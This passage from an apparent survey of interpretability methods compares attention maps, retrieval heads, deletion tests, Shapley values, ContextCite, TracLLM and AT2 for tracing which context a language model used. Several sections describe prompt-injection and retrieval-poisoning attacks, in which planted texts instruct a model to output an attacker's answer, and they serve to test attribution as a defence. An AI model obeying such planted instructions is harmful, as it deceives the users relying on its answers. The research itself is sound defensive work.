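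In autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa, each learned unit writes in a single direction. A general function such as copying any earlier word is therefore split across many units, one for each kind of content. Autoencoders and multi-token transcoders also reuse the original model's attention patterns, so they cannot explain why a head attended to a position. Lorsa learns its own patterns, but its query-key matrices can be as hard to interpret as those of the original model.

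*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used Lorsa to recover the induction mechanism in a two-layer model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers attribution graphs with Lorsa units for Qwen3-1.7B, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses extra training to make a model's attention sparse. In an example about opposites, a small set of heads carries information about "large" from one position to another and turns it into "small". The features at the two positions explain why the heads attend there. But this explanation describes the retrained model, which may not work like the original.

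### From one prompt to others

When an edit to a feature changes the answer as predicted, the feature matters for that prompt. The edit doesn't show that the model has no other way to reach the answer, or that the same heads play the same role on other prompts. Kamath and colleagues say that their labels describe only a head's role on the prompt studied.

Researchers have followed up the multiple-choice case most. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had already traced such answers to a few middle layers in other models. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, tested Haiku on 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, yet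 the heads often attended to the wrong one. Changing the query side of these heads restored most of the correct answers. The mechanism therefore applies well beyond the World War II question, and low attention to a passage doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to represent it as correct.

Evidence from other models is less clear. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* reports tests of Llama 3 models in which the question comes after the options. The causal mask then prevents information about the question from reaching the options' tokens, so no feature at those positions could generally mark the right answer. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of the questions in one set correctly, compared with 98.6% in the usual order. In all three combinations of model and question type examined, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer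 in both orders.

The post's conclusion that "correct answer" features cannot be the main mechanism doesn't quite follow, because the same heads could respond to different features in the two orders, as the post acknowledges. The answer-selection head in Haiku appears to do something similar across tasks. Splitting the Llama heads' scores into feature pairs could settle the question.

Outsiders can now look for similar heads in other models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. However, Anthropic's released code needs a trained dictionary of features for the model to split a score into feature pairs. Without one, a user could see a large weight on a word like "a" but not the Zambian feature behind it.

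## Experiments that change the attention weights

A recorded attention map does not show whether the output would have been different if the attention had gone elsewhere. Researchers can test this by overwriting the weights and running the rest of the computation. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 and started a dispute about whether attention weights explain anything.

### Different weights, same prediction

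Most of the models in that dispute were small recurrent classifiers, not transformers. These read a text one word at a time in both directions and store a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight, and the classifier predicts a label from the weighted average. These models have only one set of weights per text, so they should be an easier case for attention maps than a language model with a thousand heads.

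Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such classifiers on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital records, among other texts. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. For each text, they searched for weights as far as possible from the original ones that changed the output probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the search found weights that barely overlapped with the originals, scoring close to 0.69 on a scale where 0 means identical weights and 0.69 means no overlap. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

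The clearest exception was a classifier that detected diabetes in hospital records. When it predicted diabetes, moving the attention to other words did change the prediction, probably because only a few words in a record identify the disease.

Non-identifiability explains part of the main result. The recurrent network is another reason for it, because each hidden state can hold information from the whole text. If the classifier scores every hidden state of a bad review as strongly negative, it also scores any weighted average of them as strongly negative, whichever word has the most weight.

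Jain and Wallace also deleted each word in turn and compared the effects with the attention weights. The rank correlation was about 0.3 on long film reviews, and on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball it was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. It was much higher in a simple model that processes each word separately, which again suggests that the recurrent network's mixing of words is a large part of the reason the correlations are low.

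### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the attention layer, regardless of which words those states came from. To remove a state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1.

Serrano and Smith tested recurrent models that weigh the sentences of a document, removing either the sentence with the highest weight or a random one. In 84–90% of documents, neither removal changed the classifier's decision, although the documents typically had ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that the evidence is often redundant, since a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually that of the top sentence, so the weights contain some information.

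They then removed states in ranked order, from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight beat ranking by the weights at least 1.6 times as often as it lost, in every model that mixed neighboring words before the attention layer. In models without such mixing, the weights did about as well as the gradient or better. In models that mixed words across the whole text, the decision often didn't change until most of the states were gone.

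### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the alternative weights came from a search, not a model. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same result. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights separately for each text, and they acknowledged that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the same kind of recurrent classifier.

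The first experiment set all the attention weights equal. On the two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. These classifiers hardly needed attention, so experiments on them can't show much about whether attention explains a model's predictions. On the diabetes records, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary when nobody deliberately changes them. For some texts without signs of diabetes, the weights differed a lot between copies, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

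In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbors. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
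| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights carry information about which words matter for the task.

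The adversary in the last row comes from the remaining test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to reproduce the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This is harder than searching text by text, because one set of parameters has to work for the whole dataset, but it still succeeded to a considerable degree. On film reviews, one adversary's attention weights reached a distance of 0.405 from the original's, out of a maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Except on the anemia records, though, the simple classifier performed poorly when given adversarial weights.

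Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention is an explanation depends on what an explanation has to do. If it only has to be a plausible account that a person can follow, attention can be one of several explanations. But if it has to be faithful, their adversarial models are a reason for caution.

Jain and Wallace's less famous result, a weak correlation between attention weights and the effects of deleting words, seems to be their stronger evidence against reading the maps as lists of used words. Overwriting the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed tests whether the weights mattered, but a model can use a word through many hidden states at once. Deleting the word tests its use directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the deletion result convincing, but it isn't conclusive. Single deletions miss redundant words, and the correlation covers every word in the text, so the ranking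 of many irrelevant words can lower it.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether such maps help people. They divided 180 participants into nine groups. One group saw no explanation of the model's predictions, and each of the others saw a different kind. Participants who saw heatmaps were no better than those who saw no explanation at judging when the model would be right or wrong, but explanations based on concepts or counterfactuals did help. The model classified photographs of birds, and the heatmaps came from methods such as gradients, relevance propagation and removing parts of the image. The study is therefore evidence about heatmaps in general, and only weak evidence about attention weights in language models.

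### Retrieval heads

In a generative language model, researchers can switch off individual heads and see what the model can no longer do. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy information out of long texts. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the model writes while the head's largest attention weight is on that same token in the needle, averaged over about 600 tests per model. They call any head that scores 0.1 or more a retrieval head.

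Only about 3–6% of heads in each model tested qualified as retrieval heads. Versions of a model with further training had largely the same retrieval heads as the original, and the heads' scores in the two versions had a correlation of over 0.8. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought the score on the needle test below 50 in every model, while masking random other heads lowered it much less.

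Masking more retrieval heads changed the kind of error the model made. In one test, the needle was a sentence describing a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. The model's answer included the sandwich but not the park when some of the heads were masked. Once all of them were masked, it fluently recommended something else, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When a model hallucinated, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

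Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance outside needle-in-a-haystack tests. In Mistral-7B, it lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, and it hurt answers that depend on written reasoning, where the model has to look back at the question. Masking made little difference when the model answered the same kinds of questions without writing out its reasoning, presumably because those answers came mostly from knowledge stored in its weights.

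A fixed list of heads is a simplification. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying criterion separately to each token the model generated. In Llama 3.1-8B, about 13 heads met it at each step on average, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. Masking the heads active at each step reduced accuracy more than masking the same number from the fixed list. Other heads, including several from that list, then began to copy from the needle, but they did not make up for the loss, and accuracy was zero with 20 active heads masked.

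Part of that difference comes from the design. Lin and colleagues let the model choose a token and then disabled exactly the heads that pointed to it, so we should expect a large effect. The experiment still shows that a map of the usual retrieval heads can miss the heads that mattered for a particular word.

### Heads that retrieve without copying

The copying criterion works only if the answer appears in the text as the model will write it and the head attends to that word. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that attend to one thing and write another. In their example, the answer is the name "Yuki", but the relevant heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" in the same needle. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing that favors "Yuki". Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but raises the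 score of "Yuki" by 1.3. An attention map would wrongly rank the first head above the second.

Their method, LOCOS, measures how much each position contributes through a head to the answer's logit:

φⱼ = u · aⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here aⱼ f(xⱼ) is the vector the head adds from position j, as before, and u is the answer token's vector in the model's final matrix. A head's score is the sum of φ over the needle, minus the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. The subtraction removes heads that favor the answer regardless of where they attend.

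Gema and colleagues disabled heads by replacing each head's query with its average query over other prompts, so that the query no longer targeted anything specific. They tested this on questions that share no key words with the needle and scored the answers by their overlap with the correct one. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads with the highest LOCOS scores lowered the answer score from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 copying heads instead lowered it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. The model could still name the country a city belongs to and do simple sums, so it had not failed completely.

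Disabling heads that push toward the answer is not enough to produce this effect. When Gema and colleagues disabled heads that push toward it mainly from outside the needle, performance stayed near normal. They also repeated the scoring with plain attention weights in place of φ. This version was clearly worse at finding vital heads in three of six models, about as good in two, and better in Gemma-3-27B when they disabled 20 or 50 heads. Knowing what a head writes is therefore useful, but attention to the right passage already identifies many of the important heads.

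The results are less uniform on other tasks. Disabling the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine several paragraphs, but in the Gemma and OLMo models, disabling the copying heads did more damage on those questions. LOCOS also measures only a head's direct effect on the logit, not effects that pass through later layers. When the researchers ranked heads by a causal test of each one, only two or three of the top ten matched the LOCOS ranking. They conclude that the heads are vital as a group, though not necessarily individually.

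### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested average attention. They proposed that punctuation and function words such as "of" and "the" relay information along a sentence. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models, with a smaller version of GPT-2 in one test.

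Dangal and Shakya first averaged, across all layers and heads, the attention weight that a position gives to the token a given distance back. The average falls steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levels off. They note that part of this fall occurs because a longer text divides the same total weight among more tokens.

Next, they replaced function words with line breaks and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of content words. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing content words at 16 of 21 distances. The same was true at 7 of 20 distances in GPT-2 and at none in Llama 3.2-1B. Adding commas near likely clause boundaries did less damage than adding random words at random places, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the comma from the effect of its position. They also found that nearly every position in ordinary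 English text is close to a function word, mostly because these words are so common.

The main experiment added a constant δ to the score of every function word before the softmax, at all heads and layers:

a′ⱼ ∝ exp(scoreⱼ + δ) if token j is a function word, and exp(scoreⱼ) otherwise

Dangal and Shakya report that with δ = 2, attention on function words five tokens back was 16–24% higher. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B showed no reliable benefit. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Llama 3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points with a smaller δ.

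The reported increase of 16–24% in attention to function words may be too low. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the word's weight by 7.4 before rescaling, so in a single head the increase would be this small only if function words already held about four fifths of the attention. A larger shift would make the lack of benefit more striking. A more serious problem is that the effects are given in points of "degradation", a term the paper defines only for the decline in attention, so it isn't clear how directly they measure the quality of predictions.

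In the last experiment, a prompt contained four facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table compares the decline in attention from its level at a distance of five tokens with the success rate on this task.

| Model | Attention lost at 10 / 50 / 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 10 / 50 / 80 tokens |
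|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 51.8% / 89.7% / 91.8% | 14.5% / 15.5% / 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 44.9% / 85.4% / 89.7% | 35.5% / 44.0% / 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 38.2% / 78.8% / 81.7% | 36.0% / 67.0% / 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that the rate of decay does not predict retrieval, and they regard the gap between Llama and OPT as their best evidence. But Llama's attention declines more steeply and it also retrieves less well, as one would expect if decay mattered. The order of all three models is the same on both measures. Comparisons within each of the two larger models support the conclusion better, because both models retrieved more reliably at 80 tokens than at 10 despite having far less average attention at 80. Even this evidence is uncertain, because moving the target fact also changed the spacing between the facts.

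The study is small in other ways. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, no text was longer than 512 tokens, and the Llama results for the boost come from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the boost may have been weaker at the distances where they found no benefit.

### Vital heads and uninformative averages

These results are compatible because a few heads contribute little to an average. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so the 50 that Gema and colleagues disabled are 4.3% of the total. If each of them moved half its attention from passage A of the bridge example to passage D, the average weight on A would fall by only 0.02. The model might no longer answer correctly, even though the averaged map looked almost the same.

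The same reasoning suggests that raising attention can work if the right heads determine which tokens receive it. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also adds a constant to the scores of selected tokens at all heads, but it selects the tokens that retrieval heads attend to most at each step. On a task that involves following a path through a long list of connections, with about 16,000 tokens of context, the boost raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19% to 33%. When 16 random heads were used to select the tokens instead, accuracy was 20%. On a test with realistic long documents, however, the score rose from 43.4 to 51.2 with retrieval heads and to 47.0 with random ones, so boosting tokens selected by random heads can still bring some of the benefit.

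These models are larger than Dangal and Shakya's and the tasks differ, so the contrast between the two studies does not by itself prove that the choice of tokens is decisive. The comparison with random heads is better evidence, because everything else stayed the same.

Even attention in the right heads does not prove that a model uses the text they attend to. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list of connections grew longer. At most steps, its retrieval heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5%, although they gave it much less attention than before. A map of those heads would have highlighted the right line of the prompt for many of the model's wrong answers.

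## Experiments that remove parts of the input

Removal tests measure use more directly than attention weights do. Researchers delete part of the input and check how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. The basic test needs only the probability of that answer, so it works without attention weights or gradients. The hard part is deciding what to delete together when several sources contain the same fact.

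### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest version deletes one source at a time, where a source is whatever unit the researcher chooses, such as a sentence or a passage. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of source i as

score(i) = ln p(R | Q, C) − ln p(R | Q, C without i)

where R is the model's original answer, Q is the question and C is the context. The model does not write a new answer. The researcher feeds it the original one and reads off the probability of each token, which takes a single run. A context with n sources therefore takes n + 1 runs, or about 167 for an average Wikipedia article in TyDi QA, a common question-answering dataset, if every sentence is a source.

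In the bridge example, the model gave "1931" a probability of 0.9 with all four passages and 0.03 without A and B. Suppose the probability stays at 0.9 as long as either A or B remains, and C and D make no difference. All four leave-one-out scores are then 0. They would also be 0 if the model could give the year without any of the passages.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this would matter. A user asks when the second season of the TV series *Andor* comes out. One text in the context gives the date, and an attacker has planted another that instructs the model to output the same date. Deleting either text alone may barely change the output, so someone investigating the attack with leave-one-out could miss both.

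The opposite test gives the model only one source at a time. It identifies A and B easily but fails when the model has to combine sources. For example, if one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither text alone makes "Alice is taller than Charlie" a likely answer.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value covers both situations by averaging a source's effect over every order in which the sources could join an empty context:

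φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S ranges over all sets of sources without i, and v(S) measures how well the model can produce the answer from S alone. In a simple case, v(S) is 1 if S contains A or B and 0 otherwise. Passage A raises v from 0 to 1 whenever it is added before B, which happens in 12 of the 24 possible orders. So A and B get ½ each, and C and D get 0. If v is the log probability instead, A and B each get half the total drop of 3.4, or 1.7.

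Like integrated gradients, Shapley values can't distinguish this model from one that adds up the two passages' effects or one that needs both, but the cheaper tests can:

| What the model needs | Leave-one-out, A and B | Each passage alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Effects add up | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Both together | 1 | 0 | ½ |

A Shapley value well above the leave-one-out score is therefore a sign of redundancy, and one well below it is a sign that the model combined sources.

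An exact calculation needs v for every subset, which means 16 subsets for four passages and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences, so researchers usually sample random orders instead. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact values are feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap. Redundancy is therefore likely to be common in retrieval-augmented systems, whose users most want to know where an answer came from.

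### What redundancy does to breadth

Breadth is calculated from each passage's share of the total score, so it is undefined when all four scores are zero. In practice the scores would not be exactly zero. If deleting C lowered the log probability by 0.02 and deleting any other passage lowered it by 0.01, the shares would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, for a breadth of 3.8. A reader of the map would conclude that the model drew on nearly all the passages, even though the scores are almost entirely noise. A simple check is to compare the total of the scores, 0.05, with the drop of 3.4 from deleting A and B together.

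Shapley values give a breadth of 2.0, which correctly counts the passages but overcounts the facts. To count facts, an analyst has to group passages that state the same fact and delete each group as a unit. A and B then form a single source with a leave-one-out score of 3.4, and the breadth is 1.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many sources at once and works out their individual effects afterward. It has four steps:

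1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset, keeping each source with probability ½, and record the probability p of the original answer. Repeat this at least 32 times.
3. Convert each p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present, and use its weights as the scores.

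The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights. If yₖ is the logit after deletion k, and vₖ is a list with a 1 for every source that was kept and a 0 for every source that was not, it minimizes

Σₖ (yₖ − b − w·vₖ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the method can score more sources than it has measurements, provided that only a few sources matter. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences about the climate of Antarctica. Two sentences had weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06. Deleting both sentences changed the logit by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model described the behavior well.

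Cohen-Wang and colleagues justified the assumption that few sources matter by counting the sentences whose deletion changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. For 95% of statements, the count was at most 11 in news summaries and at most 6 in answers based on Wikipedia articles, even though some articles had hundreds of sentences. These are among the few direct measurements of breadth, but they come from deleting one sentence at a time, which would give a count of zero in the bridge example. News articles often repeat their main facts, and deleting one mention leaves the others, so the true figures for summaries could be noticeably higher.

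ContextCite avoids this problem because its random deletions often remove A and B together. With many deletions and no penalty, the fit gives each of them a weight of 2.8 on the logit scale. It still gets the redundancy wrong, because a linear model assumes that effects add up. It predicts that deleting A would lower the probability of "1931" from 0.97 to 0.69, when the real probability is 0.9 with or without A.

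### Two yardsticks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop measures what happens after deleting the k sources with the highest scores:

drop = ln p(R | Q, C) − ln p(R | Q, C without the top k)

A larger drop means that the method found sources that matter more. For k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, which tests the deletion of each source on its own. For larger k, leave-one-out can fail badly. In the bridge example, deleting both A and B produces a drop of 3.4, but leave-one-out gives no basis for ranking them above C and D.

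The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether attribution scores predict the effect of new deletions. The researcher deletes random subsets of the sources, adds up the scores of the sources that remain after each deletion, and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. An LDS of 1 means that the sums rank all the deletions in the same order as the probabilities do.

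Scores can have a high LDS and still be wrong about the effect of deleting a single passage. Suppose A and B each have a score of ½ and the other passages have 0. The scores of the passages left in the input then sum to 0, ½ or 1, while the probability is low only when both A and B are gone. The LDS, which is the rank correlation over all 16 subsets, is 0.82, even though the scores wrongly imply that deleting A alone would lower the probability.

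Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions about single articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity. Average attention came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi, so a method that works well on one model may not work well on another.

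Both measures rely on deleting text, which favors a method like ContextCite that is built to predict the effects of deletions. A separate experiment avoids this bias by inserting instructions that take over the model's answer. ContextCite scored the inserted text higher than any other source more than 95% of the time.

### Making deletions cheaper

Liu and colleagues kept leave-one-out as the goal and looked for ways to approximate it. Their system, AttriBoT, combines three shortcuts:

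- It reuses stored keys and values for all the text before the deleted source, which the mask on later tokens leaves unchanged. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times faster.
- It deletes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs with the highest scores.
- It lets a small model from the same family score the large model's answer.

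On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require information from several documents, attribution scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Together the shortcuts made attribution over 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, so computing the scores took about a thirtieth of the time the large model needed to write the answer.

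The paragraph shortcut also gave some indirect evidence that paragraphs in HotpotQA seldom state the crucial fact twice. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. If such repetition were common, deleting a whole paragraph would often have a far larger effect than that sum. The result does not show whether facts are repeated across paragraphs.

AttriBoT also approximated the large model's leave-one-out scores more closely than ContextCite did with the same amount of compute. This comparison somewhat favors AttriBoT, because ContextCite isn't designed to estimate those scores. Even a perfect approximation would reproduce any errors in the scores for redundant sources.

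TracLLM, from Wang and colleagues, speeds up the search for the K most important texts. With 200 texts and K = 5, it starts with eight groups of 25, estimates each group's Shapley value from random orderings of the groups, and keeps the five with the highest values. It then splits each remaining group in half and repeats until each group contains one text. This takes at most 58 runs per random ordering instead of 200, and the later runs are short because most of the context has been removed. Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values, the search finds all the responsible texts if there are at most K of them and either any one is enough to produce the output or the model needs them all.

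Each of the two sentences about height helps only in orders where it is added after the other, so its Shapley value, which averages over all orders, is half its full effect. TracLLM also changes this average to include only the largest effects, for example the top 20%, which restores the full value. The same change would give A and B a score of 1 each in the bridge example. A and B would be easier to find, but their scores would add up to twice the total effect and no longer measure depth.

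In the main test, Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in long documents from the MuSiQue dataset. In a second test, the context was 50 texts retrieved for a question from the Natural Questions dataset. Attackers had added five false texts per question to the collection being searched. The table shows each method's precision (the share of the texts it returned that were malicious) and its time per answer for Llama 3.1-8B.

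| Method | MuSiQue: precision / seconds | Natural Questions: precision / seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 / 8.8 | 0.11 / 1.7 |
| Model cites its own sources | 0.22 / 2.2 | 0.74 / 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 192.1 | 0.24 / 32.5 |
| Shapley, few random orders | 0.68 / 455.9 | 0.82 / 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.72 / 410.7 | 0.83 / 179.5 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 / 4.2 | 0.87 / 1.8 |
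| TracLLM | 0.94 / 403.7 | 0.89 / 144.2 |

Leave-one-out does so badly because the attacks are redundant by design, and each of the five texts can produce the false answer on its own. For the same reason, testing each text alone is almost as precise as TracLLM and takes about a hundredth of the time. TracLLM's extra running time is worthwhile only if the texts might work jointly, which these two tests hardly measure.

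Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, also reduce the number of runs, by using the results so far to choose the next deletion. Their method needs only token probabilities, so it works with closed models that return them. For models that return only text, Wang and colleagues compare the wording of the answers before and after a deletion.

### Learning which heads to trust

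All of these methods start again with every new answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead use deletions once, to learn how far each attention head predicts their effects. Their method, AT2, scores a source s as

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is a learned coefficient. The training adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict, as closely as possible, how random deletions change the logit of the answer's probability.

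With 2,000 examples and 32 deletions for each, training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. Each new map then takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has used less computation in total than running 32 deletions for every answer.

AT2 performed about as well as a separate linear model fitted to many deletions for each answer, both on Llama-3.1-8B and on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was again poor. Coefficients learned on a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned on the task itself. In one example, Phi had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. The head with the highest coefficient attended to the lengths of the three field goals, while the one with the coefficient closest to zero attended to unrelated words.

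This fits the finding that a few vital heads barely affect an average over a thousand heads. It also qualifies the earlier conclusion that attention weights are unreliable explanations. The weights contain the information, but researchers need an intervention to learn which ones to read.

In *MultAttnAttrib*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to long documents with images. For 90 questions with known evidence, they replaced the evidence with text of equal length, or an image of equal size, from another document. Of the 1,536 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-30B, they kept the eight whose attention to those positions fell the most. Finding the passage or images that these heads attend to in a new document requires only one run. This took 2.2 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds for asking the model to cite its evidence.

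The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the known evidence. MAVIS is a more elaborate way of prompting for citations. The TracLLM row uses the version that tests each text alone.

| Method | Text | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
| MAVIS | 0.764 | 0.601 | 0.544 |
| TracLLM | 0.712 | 0.373 | 0.541 |
| Heads chosen by attention alone | 0.595 | 0.712 | 0.521 |
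| Heads chosen by replacing evidence | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |

Choosing heads by intervention made no difference for text but helped with images. However, another model wrote the questions and answers from the selected evidence, and Qwen only read them, so the scores measure how well the heads locate support for a given answer. That support may not be what Qwen would use to produce its own answer.

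### Text unlike the training data

A common objection to deletion tests is that a change in the output may only show how the model reacts to input unlike its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore calls a test valid only if training included inputs altered in the same way.

The objection is stronger for some edits than for others. Deleting passage D leaves three ordinary passages and a question, which is no stranger than the original prompt. Deleting half the sentences at random, as ContextCite does, can leave an "it" with nothing to refer to. During training, AT2 keeps the text in place but blocks every attention head from attending to the excluded tokens. Ordinary models get little or no training with such gaps.

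Even when the remaining context looks natural, the original answer may no longer fit it. For example, if the answer begins "According to the second passage", deleting the first passage makes that wording wrong. The answer's probability may then fall even though the model can still find the fact.

In reply, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes training on incomplete text from the start, as with its diffusion model, Steerling-8B. For each block of text, the training software drew a masking rate between 0 and 1 and masked each token with that probability, so the model has seen blocks with a few tokens missing and others almost blank. The paper credits Madsen and colleagues with a similar approach in 2024, when they fine-tuned existing models on masked text.

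This is a good answer for tests that replace a token with the mask. It is less convincing for the paper's maps, which use integrated gradients between the mask's vector and the real token's vector. Each token in training was either masked or present, so the model never received the vectors in between, although the paper describes the path as a series of states that the model was trained on.

Masking also tests something different from deletion, because a mask marks where unknown text stood and Steerling-8B learned to guess that text. Masked training does not solve the problem of redundancy, because if the mask covers "1931" in passage A, the model can still infer the year from passage B. It also does not help researchers study models that others have already trained in the usual way.

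For those models, replacing a passage with another of the same length, as Tran and colleagues did, at least keeps the input close to ordinary text. The choice of replacement matters, because a passage about a different bridge that opened in 1952 could mislead the model instead of only removing information.

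## Tests of whether the maps are right

Nobody has an independent record of why a language model gave an answer, so researchers can't check a map against one. They usually use deletion tests instead, which are a reasonable check on a map made from attention weights or gradients. But if the map was made by deletion, the test partly repeats the method that produced it.

### Circular tests

One common test deletes the highest-ranked word and checks whether the model's decision changes. Another correlates the scores with the effect of deleting each word on its own. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that no method can beat leave-one-out on either test, even though it misses redundant words, because it scores each word by the effect of deleting it. Similarly, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method that satisfies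 completeness automatically passes a test of whether its scores add up to the change in output.

Two widely used tests delete or keep several pieces at once. Rank the L pieces of a text from most to least important, and let f be the probability of the model's original output. Then

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [f(full text) − f(text without the top l pieces)]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [f(full text) − f(only the top l pieces)]

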